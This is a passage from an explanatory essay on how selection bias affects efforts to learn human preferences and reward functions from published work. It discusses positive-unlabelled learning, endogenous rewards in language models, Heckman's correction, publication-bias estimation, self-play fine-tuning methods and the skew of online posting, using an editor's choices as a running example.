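where c is now the average of e(x). This is the selection equation again, with the works people would want as the candidate pool. Their examples have the same trouble as the magazine. Whether someone clicks on an advertisement depends partly on where it appears on the page, and whether a sick person gets a diagnosis depends partly on whether she can easily see a doctor. When the selection process is known, a learner can allow for it. When it is unknown, more assumptions are necessary.

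One fairly mild assumption is that clear positives are more likely to be selected than borderline ones, and that nothing else affects selection. The estimated probabilities are then wrong, but the ranking is still correct. This assumption might suit an editor with good judgment and too little time, who always notices brilliant stories but notices decent ones only some of the time. It doesn't suit an editor who also favours famous names or short pieces. And if she favours her friends, no feature of the text would show it. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) treats this as the limit of the approach, because modelling is impossible when selection depends on something missing from the data, unless someone supplies it.

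Published works violate two more of the method's conditions. Elkan and Noto assume that no negative item is selected, which is reasonable for a curated protein database but not for a magazine that prints a weak story because its author is well known. Their method for estimating the number of positives also requires the selected and unselected items to come from one collection. A developer would more likely take back issues from one place and amateur stories from another, and then the proportion of positives can't be identified.

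### Does a language model already contain a reward function?

Several papers argue that a language model trained only to predict text has already learned a reward function. If they are right, nobody needs rejected works, a candidate pool or labels to recover one.

Hao, Liu and Mou (2022), in *Teacher Forcing Recovers Reward Functions for Text Generation*, gave an early version of the argument. (Teacher forcing is the technical name for training a model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in real text.) For every possible next token the model calculates a raw score f, and converts the scores to probabilities:

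P(next token) = exp(f(token)) ÷ sum of exp(f) over all tokens

Training adjusts the scores so that the real text becomes as probable as possible.

Hao and colleagues then look at the same text through inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward function that would explain someone's behaviour. The writer makes a choice at every token, and q is the total reward she can expect from that point on if she chooses a given token. As they acknowledge, many reward functions would explain the same text. To settle on one, they adopt an assumption that is common in this field:

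P(writer chooses token) = exp(q(token)) ÷ sum of exp(q) over all tokens

The two formulas have the same form, so the scores that best predict the text are also the values that best explain it. The reward for a token is then its score minus the highest score available at the next step.

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on the second formula. Under that formula, writers choose a token more often only because it is more valuable to them, so whatever they write often must be valuable. The formula also treats every token in the vocabulary as available to every writer at each step, and no text as harder to write than any other. This amounts to giving every possible text the same pool share in the selection equation. Reward is then the log of the corpus share plus a constant, so the most common text is the most preferred.

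Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, take the argument furthest. They call the reward endogenous, since it comes from inside the model, and for a complete response it works out as

reward = α × ln P(response | prompt) + a term that depends only on the prompt

where α is a positive constant. They say openly that a response which occurs often in the training data gets a higher reward. They also prove that comparisons based on this reward are close to the true ones if the model predicts its training text closely enough. But the theorem assumes that whoever wrote the text was already acting optimally for the true reward, with a certain amount of randomness. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, likewise gives near-optimal expert demonstrations as a condition of the result.

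The magazine shows what happens when the condition fails. Suppose each piece is headed with its kind, and a developer trains a model on the back issues. The model learns to write the heading "mystery" four times for every three times it writes "elegy". With α set to 1, the mystery heading therefore scores higher by ln(4/3), or 0.29. But the editor's own choices favoured elegies by 1.10, so the scores reverse her preference even though the model has learned the corpus perfectly. The error is exactly ln 4, because the magazine received four times as many mysteries as elegies.

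A misconception that half of all people believe would receive about the same reward as the truth. Length also distorts the reward. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, none of which can be positive, so a twelve-line elegy will nearly always outscore a twenty-page mystery, regardless of which one people prefer.

The assumption is easier to defend for examples that people wrote or chose to show a model what a good answer looks like. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) uses such datasets for tasks such as summarising articles and solving school maths problems. It rewrites one method of inverse reinforcement learning as ordinary next-token training plus a penalty, which is largest when the model's probabilities don't fit any consistent estimate of future reward. With the penalty, models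 of up to three billion parameters did slightly better on the tasks and gave more varied answers. The method still treats its dataset as the work of an expert, but every example is an attempt at a set task, so the people who wrote them were at least choosing from similar options. This is not true of a scrape of the internet, which includes legal notices, jokes, spam and love letters, all written for different purposes.

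Li and colleagues claim much more, that their reward exists in any model trained to predict text. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, their method scored 70.2%, and the best of four reward models trained on preference data scored 70.1%. The lead came from chat, where their method scored 84.7%. On code it scored 53.2%, barely above chance. But they ran this test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developers had already tuned to follow instructions, so the result doesn't show which responses the method would favor with an untuned model.

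Another of their tests suggests that such a model doesn't contain a single reward function. They told it to judge on behalf of different professional fields. With the instruction for literature and art, it picked the preferred answer 63% of the time in that field but only 32% of the time in the academic field. The academic instruction raised the academic figure to 77%. This is useful for anyone who wants an adjustable judge, but someone still has to decide whose preferences to ask for.

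They then used the reward for reinforcement learning on a mathematics model, and its average score on five maths benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. This is a real improvement, but mathematics is a favourable case because a problem usually has one right answer and many possible wrong ones, so the most probable answer has a good chance of being correct. Hao and colleagues had tested their own reward on dialogue and paraphrase. They measured success mainly by how many short word sequences the output shared with a human-written reference. Their method scored higher than its rivals, but this measures resemblance to the corpus and can't show whether readers liked the result.

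Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model might reward itself for outputs that fit its learned patterns but are false or harmful. They also show that a second round of the same training brings no further gain, because the first round already makes the model optimal for its own reward. In *LC-ERD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call the underlying problem mimetic bias, meaning that the reward measures how likely a statement is and ignores whether it follows logically. To correct the reward, they have the model write several solutions to each problem, keep those that pass a check, and use the agreement among them. They report reasoning accuracy 8.5% to 14.2% higher than with standard endogenous rewards. They use no human preference data, but the check gives them a set of attempts that includes the failures, which a corpus lacks.

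### Rejections and weights

Direct preference optimisation handles the pool correctly. Its reward is the log of a ratio, the probability of an answer under the trained model divided by its probability under the frozen starting model, so the starting model plays the part of the candidate pool. A developer who had a magazine's submissions as well as its back issues could copy this. She would train one model on everything the magazine received and another on what it printed, and subtract the first model's log-probability from the second's. A text would then score highly only if it was more typical of the printed works than of the submissions. (If she later trained on selected outputs of her own model, the pool would change with every round.)

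Some organisations do keep the necessary records. In *What Do Editors Maximize?*, Card and DellaVigna (2020) matched anonymised submissions to four leading economics journals with the papers' citations. These data let one calculate acceptance rates for any kind of paper, as in the magazine example. They found that the editors followed the referees' recommendations closely, so a reward function fitted to the editors' acceptances would largely describe the referees' preferences. It would also leave out the papers that economists never submitted.

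A record can also look more complete than it is. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) gives the example of doctors who test both healthy and ill patients but store only the positive results. Similarly, if a magazine reads every submission but files only its acceptance letters, nobody can later tell the works its editor rejected from those she never saw.

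If we know each work's selection probability, we can correct a corpus by weighting each work by one divided by that probability. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, built the selection process into a method for positive and unlabelled data. They found that allowing for a possible selection bias improved their classifiers even when they didn't know the selection process.

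When we want to learn preferences, this weighting can easily remove the wrong thing. If we weight each printed mystery by 20 and each printed elegy by 6.67, we turn the 40 and 30 printed back into the 800 and 200 submitted, which erases the evidence of the editor's taste. Weighting is useful for selection steps whose choices we want to ignore. Suppose an archive saved all 40 mysteries but only 10 of the 30 elegies, because its software rarely reached the poetry pages. Weighting each saved elegy by three restores the printed counts, which still reflect the editor's choices.

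Weighting can't correct for the absence of a kind of work that had no chance of selection, because the corpus contains no examples of it. Weighting also becomes unreliable when the chance of selection is small. If one finished draft in 500 reaches a corpus, each work in the corpus has to represent 500 drafts, and a single unusual story can change the estimate a great deal.

### Heckman's correction

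Sometimes a corpus includes an outcome, such as readers' ratings, that exists only for published works. Economists faced the same problem with wages, which they can observe only for people who have jobs. The best-known solution is James Heckman's two-step correction. *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1979) treats selection bias as the result of leaving a variable out of a regression, and shows how to estimate that variable and include it.

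Suppose readers rate the magazine's printed works, and we want to know how they would have rated all the submissions. The first step fits a model of selection, which predicts each submission's chance of acceptance from its recorded features, such as kind and length. From that chance one calculates a number called the inverse Mills ratio. It is the average amount of unrecorded merit or luck, in standard deviations, that a work with those features must have had to get in, assuming that such merit and luck follow a bell curve. For a mystery, with its 5% chance, the ratio is 2.06, and for an elegy, with 15%, it is 1.55. The second step predicts the ratings with this ratio as an extra variable:

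average rating of printed works = rating predicted from features + b × inverse Mills ratio

If whatever impressed the editor also pleases readers, b is positive. The ratings are then too high for both kinds of work, and more so for mysteries, because a mystery had to be more exceptional to get published.

The first step needs the features of the rejected works, so nobody can do it with only the published ones. The method also works much better with a variable that affects selection but not the outcome, which economists call an exclusion restriction. For the magazine, this might be the number of free pages in the month when a story arrived. A story is more likely to get in when there is more room, and readers presumably don't care how much room there was. But free pages may still affect the outcome, since a story published in a crowded month would appear beside stronger rivals and might seem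 worse by comparison.

Without such a variable, the first step draws on the same features as the second. The correction is then nearly a combination of variables already in the regression, so their effects are hard to separate. Bushway, Johnson and Slocum (2007) warn in *Is the Magic Still There?* that this can make the estimates very imprecise. They examined 25 articles in the journal *Criminology* that used the correction, and only four had a potentially valid variable of this kind, known as an exclusion restriction. In research on business strategy, *Misaccounting for endogeneity* found that only 54 of 165 papers claimed to have one. In its simulations, the correction without a valid exclusion restriction often gave less reliable results than no correction at all. For published works, a good candidate for the variable would usually come from someone who knows how the magazine runs, and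 no statistical test on the stories could replace that knowledge.

### Inferring selection from the published results

The remedies so far require either rejected works or known selection probabilities. In *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias*, Andrews and Kasy (2019) show how to estimate relative selection probabilities without either for one kind of artifact, the scientific result.

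They describe each result by z, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. By convention, researchers call a result significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Suppose journals publish all significant results and one in ten of the others. Now someone repeats the published experiments with the same number of participants and reports every outcome. The original and the repeat measure the same thing equally well, so before publication a significant original with an insignificant repeat is exactly as common as the reverse. Among the published experiments, the first pattern will be ten times as common as the second. In general, for any two values a and b,

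p(b) ÷ p(a) = frequency of (original b, repeat a) ÷ frequency of (original a, repeat b)

where p is the probability of publication. This requires that only the original result affected whether the pair became visible. It would fail if journals printed replications only when they debunked something.

Their second method compares precise studies with imprecise ones on the same topic, so it needs no repeats. It assumes the true effects don't vary with precision. The results of the imprecise studies should then look like those of the precise ones with more noise. If small, insignificant results are missing among the imprecise studies, the size of the gap shows how strongly publication favoured significant results.

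Andrews and Kasy applied both methods to 18 laboratory experiments in economics that another team had repeated. They estimated that insignificant results were 2.9% as likely to be published as significant ones using the first method, and 3.8% using the second. After they corrected for this, the margins of error for 12 of the 18 effects included zero, compared with two before. The methods depend on different assumptions, so their close agreement is reassuring, although 18 experiments is a small sample. The 2.9% also partly reflects how the other team chose what to repeat, since it picked the most important significant finding from each paper. In 73 psychology studies, significant results were more than 100 times as likely to be published as results that were not significant even at the looser 10% level. In research on the minimum wage, studies that found a significant loss of jobs were about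 three times as likely to be published as studies with insignificant results.

These methods recover publication probabilities only up to scale. If every result were half as likely to appear, the published record would look the same, so estimating the overall rate would require data on unpublished results. This hardly matters for learning preferences, because halving every probability subtracts ln 2 from every reward and leaves the differences unchanged. A result that is about 34 times as likely to be published has a reward about 3.5 higher, a difference more than three times the editor's preference for elegies. But Andrews and Kasy don't try to separate the choices of researchers, who may never write up a disappointing result, from those of journals, which may reject it, so the 3.5, like the 0.41 for elegies, reflects the combined choices of everyone involved.

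Researchers could estimate publication bias in science without the rejected results because statistical theory describes how unselected results should be distributed, and because repeating an experiment gives a new result that nobody selected. There is no such theory for poems. The nearest thing to a repeated experiment might be a poet's complete notebooks, if her heirs published everything in them. Comparing the notebooks with the poems she placed in magazines could show how strongly publication favoured, say, short poems or rhyming ones, provided she wrote the same way for herself as for editors.

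## What happens when models are trained on published work without labels?

A developer who has a magazine's back issues but not its rejected submissions can produce substitutes for the rejects. Most attempts to learn preferences from existing work do some version of this. The developer takes an existing text or picture, produces something that is probably worse, and trains a model on the pair much as if a person had compared them and preferred the existing work. The substitutes take almost no effort to make. But nobody compared the two, so the developer is assuming that the existing work is better, and how safe that assumption is depends heavily on where the substitute came from.

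### Model output as the loser

The simplest way to get losing answers is to have the model write them. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) did this in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, using a method they called SPIN. They took a seven-billion-parameter model that had already trained on a large set of example conversations, and gave it 50,000 prompts from that set. They paired each of its answers with the set's own answer, marked the set's answer as the winner, and trained the model on these pairs with a method nearly the same as direct preference optimisation (DPO). The improved model then answered the prompts again, which produced better losing answers for the next round.

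One prompt asks how most commuters in Southampton travel. The answer in the dataset includes a disclaimer about having no current data and suggests the bus. The model initially made up exact percentages for cars, bicycles and walking, but no longer did so after one round of SPIN.

Training on the winning answers alone for a second and third pass added no more than about a point to the average score on six benchmarks, while SPIN raised it from 58.1 to 63.2. By its second round, SPIN had overtaken a model trained with DPO on about 62,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4. So the model learns something extra from the losing answers, presumably because they contain the mistakes it still makes.

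These benchmarks mostly consist of questions with known answers, such as school maths problems, so they don't measure whether people liked the new answers better. The responses treated as winners came from UltraChat, a collection of conversations that its makers generated with OpenAI's chat models, though Chen and colleagues call them human responses. SPIN's results are therefore evidence of how well a small model can learn from a stronger one, and much weaker evidence about learning from published work.

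We can still ask what SPIN would learn from a real corpus. Its reward for an answer depends on how much more probable the new model makes that answer than the old one did. If training worked perfectly, the reward would be

reward = ln(share of the set's answers ÷ share of the model's answers) + constant

This is the formula for recovering an editor's preference from her submissions, except that the model's output replaces the candidate pool. The editor in the earlier example preferred elegies by 1.10, but 57% of what she printed was mysteries because 80% of her submissions were. If a model starts out writing as many elegies as mysteries, SPIN's reward is 0.29 higher for mysteries. If it writes 80% mysteries, as her contributors did, the reward is 1.10 higher for elegies, which is the correct preference. Once it writes 57% mysteries, the reward is the same for both and training stops. The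 reward measures how the corpus differs from the model's output, so it matches the editor's taste only if the model writes the same mix as her contributors.

Chen and colleagues prove that SPIN converges only when the model's answers have the same distribution as those in the training set. They acknowledge that this limits how good the model can become.

In practice SPIN often gets worse before it reaches that point. In *SPACE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) attribute this to training on only the gap between the two rewards. When the model's answer is identical to the set's, the gap is zero whatever the model does, so nothing keeps the model where it is. The gap can also grow while the model becomes less likely to write either answer. In their tests, both rewards fell, and the gap widened only because the reward of the model's own answer fell faster. Their replacement, SPACE, scores each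 answer separately on whether it came from the set or from the model, which still gives a training signal after the gap has closed.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, keep the comparison but add a third answer, which the model wrote before any self-play. The dataset's answer should score higher than the current model's, and the current model's should score higher than the original model's. If the current model catches up with the dataset, the comparison with the original model still provides a training signal. They also replace SPIN's reward with the plain log-probability of an answer. Under SPIN, in nearly half of the examples they checked, the dataset's answer had a higher reward than the model's own answer even though the model was less likely to write it.

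The table gives average scores on ten benchmarks. Both papers tested both starting models, but the table shows only one model from each paper. The two papers also used partly different benchmarks, so each new method can be compared only with the SPIN run above it.

| Starting model | Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | SPIN | 48.4 | 48.5 | 47.8 | 49.3 | 48.6 | 48.6 |
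| Mistral-7B | SPACE | 48.4 | 50.2 | 51.5 | 51.8 | 52.0 | 52.4 |
| Zephyr-7B | SPIN | 38.6 | 40.1 | 39.8 | 41.1 | 40.9 | 40.6 |
| Zephyr-7B | Triplets | 38.6 | 39.8 | 42.6 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 43.5 |

Both repairs stop the decline. The triplet method scored only 41.8 without the third answer, which therefore accounts for more than half of its lead over SPIN. But these are still benchmark scores, and two of the ten benchmarks, one on school maths and one on following exact instructions, produced nearly nine-tenths of the triplet method's improvement. Both papers also took their winning answers from UltraChat.

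SPIN and these two successors keep the reward inside the language model. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used inverse reinforcement learning to train a separate reward model that scores example answers above the current model's answers. They then used reinforcement learning to raise the current model's score, and repeated both steps with its new answers. In one experiment, a model with one billion parameters learned to summarise Reddit posts. A GPT-4 model compared its summaries with those of the much larger model that had written its examples. The small model won 24% of the time after imitation alone and 33% after the new training. It needed no labels of its own, but the larger model had learned from human comparisons of summaries, so the small model still depended on labels indirectly.

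### Damaged copies as the loser

Researchers can also spoil a good work. RealAlign, a method by Chen and colleagues (a different team from SPIN's), does this with professional photographs. Software finds the part of each photograph that stands out most, and an old image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, repaints it. A portrait might end up with a smeared face against an intact background.

They then trained two generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 itself and the newer 3.5 Medium, on 512 photographs and their damaged copies. The first stage, similar to SPIN, made the photographs more probable than the generator's own pictures. The second used DPO, with each photograph as the winner and its damaged copy as the loser. Both generators improved on all six automated measures. They matched or beat generators trained with DPO on 851,000 human-labelled pairs, except for one score that was slightly lower.

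Eighteen people also compared the newer generator's pictures. The majority preferred RealAlign's version to the original generator's for 11 of 15 anime prompts and 11 of 15 concept-art prompts, although RealAlign's version had been trained on photographs. They preferred it to the DPO version for 9 of the anime prompts and 10 of the concept-art prompts, which is not far from what chance would produce with so few prompts.

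A damaged copy of a photograph is a safer choice for the worse image in a pair than a model's ordinary output, because repainting half a face rarely improves it. But a generator can learn only about damage from such a pair. The photograph and its copy show the same scene from the same angle, so comparing them gives no information about why the photographer chose that scene, or why she published this shot and deleted others. The scores are consistent with this, as the second stage alone gave the older generator nearly all of its gain in technical image quality but less than a quarter of its gain on PickScore, an automated measure of which pictures people prefer. The first stage alone gave more than half of the PickScore gain but little of the gain in technical quality. If the training picked up photographers' tastes at all, it did so in the first stage, where they were mixed with every other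 difference between a photograph and a generated picture.

### Published text as a reference answer

Published text can be used to choose between answers a model has written, rather than as the winning answer itself. PUGC, the method in *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025), starts with about 60,000 documents from a large collection of web pages, Stack Exchange posts, code and other text. A model reads each document, writes a question that a reader might have wanted it to answer, and checks that the document answers it. The model then writes several answers to the question, and a second model, the judge, scores them using the document as a reference. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers become the winner and loser for DPO.

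Tan and colleagues tested the result on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4 Turbo's own. The score is a win rate adjusted for length, because longer answers tend to win regardless of quality. Their starting model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, scored 17.1%. Training it with ordinary DPO raised the score to 26.56%, and training it with PUGC raised the score to 35.93%. The ordinary DPO run used 60,000 prompts from an existing training set and the same judge as PUGC, but without a reference.

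The published text supplied both the questions and the references, and both contributed to this gain of 9.4 points. When the researchers kept the new questions but took the references away from the judge, the score was 31.1%. About half of the gain therefore came from practising on better questions, and the other half from showing the judge what someone had written. When they gave the judge a random document for each question, the score fell to 16.7%, slightly below where the model started.

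So the reference has to be relevant, but it apparently doesn't have to be good. The researchers had another model rate the documents from 1 to 5, and training on those rated 2 or 3 worked nearly as well as training on those rated 4 or 5. The number of documents mattered much more. If the benefit came from the writers' preferences, one would expect careful documents to help more than sloppy ones, because they should reflect more of those preferences. The result makes sense if the judge uses the document as an answer key. If the question is why a loaf didn't rise, a rambling, misspelt forum post that blames dead yeast would help the judge pick the answer that mentions yeast, and a private note saying the same thing would help just as much.

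Facts probably don't explain all of the improvement. In a further test, the researchers used book reviews from Goodreads, where a reference is mostly somebody's opinion. GPT-4 Turbo rated the resulting model's answers to questions about books above those of models trained on general documents or on the same reviews without references. The model may have learned something about readers' tastes, or only how people talk about books. One could test which by using references that agree on the facts of a book but disagree about whether it is good, and checking whether the model's opinions follow them.

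### One author's complete works

In another experiment, training consisted only of imitating a very narrow corpus, with no rejected texts for comparison. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Three 2024 AI models that their makers have since replaced, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, received the same instructions, including 20 sample passages by each author.

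The researchers then bought the complete works of 30 living authors, cut them into short passages and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author, training it to turn the descriptions back into the original passages. They left out of the training data the passages they would ask the models to write in the test.

The 28 writers and 516 general readers with college degrees compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. The results are odds ratios, the odds that a reader chose the AI passage divided by the odds that she chose the human one. Odds ratios can make differences look larger than percentages do, so the table gives both. The percentages for prompted AI were calculated from the odds ratios.

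| Readers | Question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Which is better written? | 0.13 (27% chose AI) | 1.87 (58%) |
| Trained writers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| General readers | Which is better written? | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| General readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |

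Fine-tuning also removed most signs of machine writing. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Trained writers chose a prompted passage less often the more machine-like Pangram rated it, and this link nearly disappeared after fine-tuning. Chakrabarty and colleagues point to clichés as one cause, though clichés explained only about 16% of the link.

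The two AI columns aren't quite comparable, because the fine-tuned test covered fewer authors (30) and only one of the three models. Still, readers' opinion of the writing improved for 24 of those 30 authors. The human passages were imitations by talented people paid $75 for each one, so we can't conclude that readers would choose the AI over Han Kang herself.

Despite these limits, the result is some evidence against the view that imitation can't teach a model what people want. Imitating the whole internet gives a model everyone's habits, but imitating thirty authors, one at a time, gave a model habits that readers liked. Literature students had picked those authors as worth imitating, so in this case much of the information about preferences came from the choice of corpus.

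### Labels inside the tools

In these experiments, "without labels" usually means that nobody labelled anything for this particular training run. Human judgments often came in with the tools.

RealAlign's photographs came from photography platforms, and the builders of the dataset had already filtered them for aesthetic quality. Chen and colleagues then cut 25,096 photographs to 512 by keeping the more colourful ones, discarding pairs in which the damage hardly showed, and selecting the photographs with the highest PickScore. PickScore is a reward model trained on people's choices between generated pictures, so human labels helped to select the training data. They also influenced the evaluation, because PickScore was one of the six measures. The largest gain was on another measure, HPSv3, which comes from the same research project as the photographs and may give higher scores to pictures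 like them.

The researchers tested how much their own filtering mattered. Without it, the older generator's gain on PickScore fell from 0.39 to 0.23, and its gain on ImageReward, another model of human preferences, fell from 0.22 to 0.06. Its gain in technical quality barely changed. Hidden labels therefore seem to explain much of the improvement in predicted human preference, but very little of the improvement in sharpness and detail. This run still started from the professional photographs, so it doesn't show what would happen with ordinary snapshots.

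PUGC relies on hidden labels in both its document filter and its judge. The filter used quality scores from Llama-3-70B, a model that its developer had already tuned to follow instructions, but the results were much the same without the filter. The choice of judge mattered much more. Tan and colleagues used Prometheus, a model trained to grade answers against a reference. When they replaced it with a reward model that had done very well on a standard test, the score dropped to 16.1%, below the starting point, even with the documents as references. The published text helped only when the judge had already been trained to use references.

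Reusing old labels is sensible and can save a developer a lot of money. It is a problem only when someone credits the published work with information that came from the labels. A fair comparison gives both sides the same hidden help from labels. In PUGC's comparison, the ordinary DPO model had the same judge, so the 4.8 points that the references added can't have come from the judge alone.

### Is the human work better?

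SPIN, SPACE and the first stage of RealAlign all assume that the existing work is better than whatever the model produces. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) provided evidence against this well before any of them. It used Reddit posts whose authors had added short summaries. Paid readers compared these with summaries by early language models, judging how well each would inform someone who couldn't see the post. They preferred the summaries from a model that had only learned to imitate the authors 43% of the time. They preferred those from a model a tenth of its size, trained on readers' comparisons, 61% of the time. A larger version of that second model was still preferred about 65% of the time after the researchers adjusted for summary length.

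If a developer had skipped the readers and marked every author's summary as the winner, 43% of the labels would have been wrong from the start by the readers' standard. If the model had then improved as much as the one trained on comparisons did, most of the labels would have been wrong. This is a serious problem for self-play, because its labels become less reliable as the model gets better. The problem may not have come up on UltraChat, because a much stronger model wrote the winning answers.

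The people who wrote the posts weren't necessarily bad at summarising. One young man wanted tips for a first date at the beach, and his summary says he is terrified. The model's summary says he is a bit nervous and excited, which is closer to his post but less fun to read. He may have wanted sympathy or a laugh, while the paid readers wanted information. His published summary may have been exactly what he preferred, but it wasn't the best example of what these readers preferred.

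The same study included news articles that came with reference summaries. Readers preferred the first three sentences of the article to the reference, and the researchers generally agreed when they checked for themselves. Journalists had written those three sentences too, so a developer who relied on the references would have chosen the human-written text that readers liked less.

Newer comparisons make the assumption look even weaker. General readers in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues thought passages from AI models that were prompted, without fine-tuning, were better written than the human ones. The researchers also cite a 2026 quiz in *The New York Times*, in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages without knowing the source, and 54% preferred the AI's. People who take an online quiz aren't a random sample of readers, and 54% is close to an even split. But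 even if readers were evenly split, a developer who always labeled the human passage as the winner would contradict about half of their choices.

Chen and colleagues found something similar with pictures. When they repeated their training with popular AI-generated images in place of the photographs, the older generator scored higher on all six measures. Popularity is a kind of label, so this wasn't a clean comparison of human and machine work. The automated judges may also be biased, because many were trained on comparisons between generated pictures. Still, if the photographs were useful because people made them, replacing them with AI images should have lowered the scores.

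### Quality or human origin?

If the human work wins every pair, a reward model can score perfectly by learning to tell which work is human. Suppose a developer pairs letters to a local newspaper with letters by a chatbot. The human letters will probably be better informed about the town, but they will also contain more spelling mistakes, old grudges and references to recent events. All of these help identify the winner, so the reward model may learn to reward any of them.

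SPACE makes this explicit. Wang and colleagues show that with equal numbers of real and synthetic answers, the ideal reward gives

P(answer is real) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−reward))

In the Bradley-Terry formula, if one answer's reward is 1.10 higher than another's, people prefer it 75% of the time. In SPACE, the same arithmetic converts a reward of 1.10 into a 75% chance that an answer came from the dataset. This probability doesn't measure whether anyone likes the answer.

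The experiment with authors' styles roughly tests how much this matters. Pangram never flagged a human passage and flagged nearly every prompted AI passage, so a reward that measured only human origin would have favored the human passage almost every time. It would have matched about 73% of the trained writers' judgments of quality, but only 43% of the general readers'. After fine-tuning, it could hardly have distinguished the passages, although the trained writers agreed with one another about quality more than before. Human origin is a reasonable substitute for quality when machine writing has obvious faults and the audience minds them. As those faults disappear, the reward depends more on other signs of human origin, such as spelling mistakes and grudges.

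PUGC avoids the problem because a machine wrote both answers in every pair. RealAlign reduces it by keeping most of each picture the same, although a generator could still learn little more than to avoid the traces of repainting. Chen and colleagues got similar results with two other repainting models and when they generated the losing picture from scratch, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on the traces of one program.

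A developer can also test a trained reward on comparisons it was not trained on. Zeng and colleagues used RewardBench, which measures how often a reward scores the better of two answers higher. They had trained their reward model on UltraChat, treating the collection's answers as winners and their own model's answers as losers. Training raised its accuracy from 56% to 70%. The reward inside a SPIN model, which had learned from the same kind of pairs, was correct only 39% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Zeng and colleagues credit their advantage to keeping the reward model separate from the language model. Their reward model improved most on ordinary conversation, rising from 37% to 80%. On safety questions it fell from 62% to 49%, perhaps because UltraChat contains few requests that a model ought to refuse.

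## Who publishes, and what do platforms and dataset builders keep?

All of these training methods start from published works, and on many websites a few people do nearly all of the publishing. On the four health forums covered by *The 1% Rule in Four Digital Health Social Networks* (2014), the most active 1% of members wrote 73.6% of the posts, the next 9% wrote 24.7%, and the other 90% wrote 1.7%. Members in the top 1% averaged about 660 posts each, nearly 3,900 times as many as members in the bottom 90%. In a corpus of everything on those forums, the tastes of an average member of the top 1% would count for that much more.

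On Twitter, too, a minority of users wrote most of the tweets by American adults, according to *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter* (McClain, Widjaya and colleagues, 2021). Political tweets come from an even smaller group. According to the Daily Herald's *Most political tweets you see are from a small group of users*, 10% of adult users in the United States wrote 97% of the tweets that mentioned national politics. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but relatively few people wrote most of it, and men and city dwellers are overrepresented among them, as *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) points out.

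The psychologists Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel compare social media to a funhouse mirror because a small group of extreme users distorts the picture of everyone else. Van Bavel discussed the idea with Yang, Young and Vela in *How a small but vocal minority of social media users distort reality*. The University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026) adds that political parties can mistake this minority for the public when choosing policies.

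For *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) asked people what share of Reddit accounts had posted at least one severely toxic comment over 18 months. The average guess was 41%, and the true figure was 3.1%. But those few accounts had written a third of everything on the site, toxic or not, and people guessed that share almost correctly. They knew roughly how much these accounts wrote and assumed that a similar share of users had written it. A model trained on text without author labels could easily make the same mistake. The 3.1% figure counts a comment as severely toxic only if nine readers in ten would find it toxic. If the threshold is five in ten, the figure rises to a third of accounts.

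Review sites have a different gap, in the middle of the scale. In 2005, most ratings of books, DVDs and videos on Amazon had five stars, some had one, and few fell in between. In an experiment, researchers asked everyone in a group to review the same music CD. Only 3% gave it five stars and 7% gave it one. Most opinions were moderate, and the average was lower than on Amazon, so someone who saw only the Amazon ratings would wrongly conclude that the CD divides its listeners. People usually buy a CD because they expect to like it, and then mostly review it only if they love it or hate it. *The Extreme Distribution of Online Reviews* (Stahl, 2019) found the same polarized pattern in 280 million reviews from 25 platforms, though its strength depended on how selective customers were about what they reviewed.

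A developer who knows who wrote what can limit how many works she takes from each author. This would stop the busiest members of a forum from dominating, but it can't add the preferences of people who never post. In *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) studied how these people differ from those who post. They placed 520 Americans in six private Reddit communities to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks. Only 331 wrote anything. Those who only read were more likely than the others to find the discussions toxic, disrespectful and unenjoyable. Yet among the people who did comment, those who found the discussions most toxic wrote the most. Treating all this arguing as a sign that people enjoy it could therefore be a mistake for both groups.

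### Why people publish

The economist Timur Kuran, whose theory Oswald and colleagues use, explains political speech by what the speaker stands to gain from the issue, how speaking affects her reputation, and her need to say what she really thinks. Novelists and researchers have similar motives for publishing, and each motive makes the work evidence of a different person's preferences.

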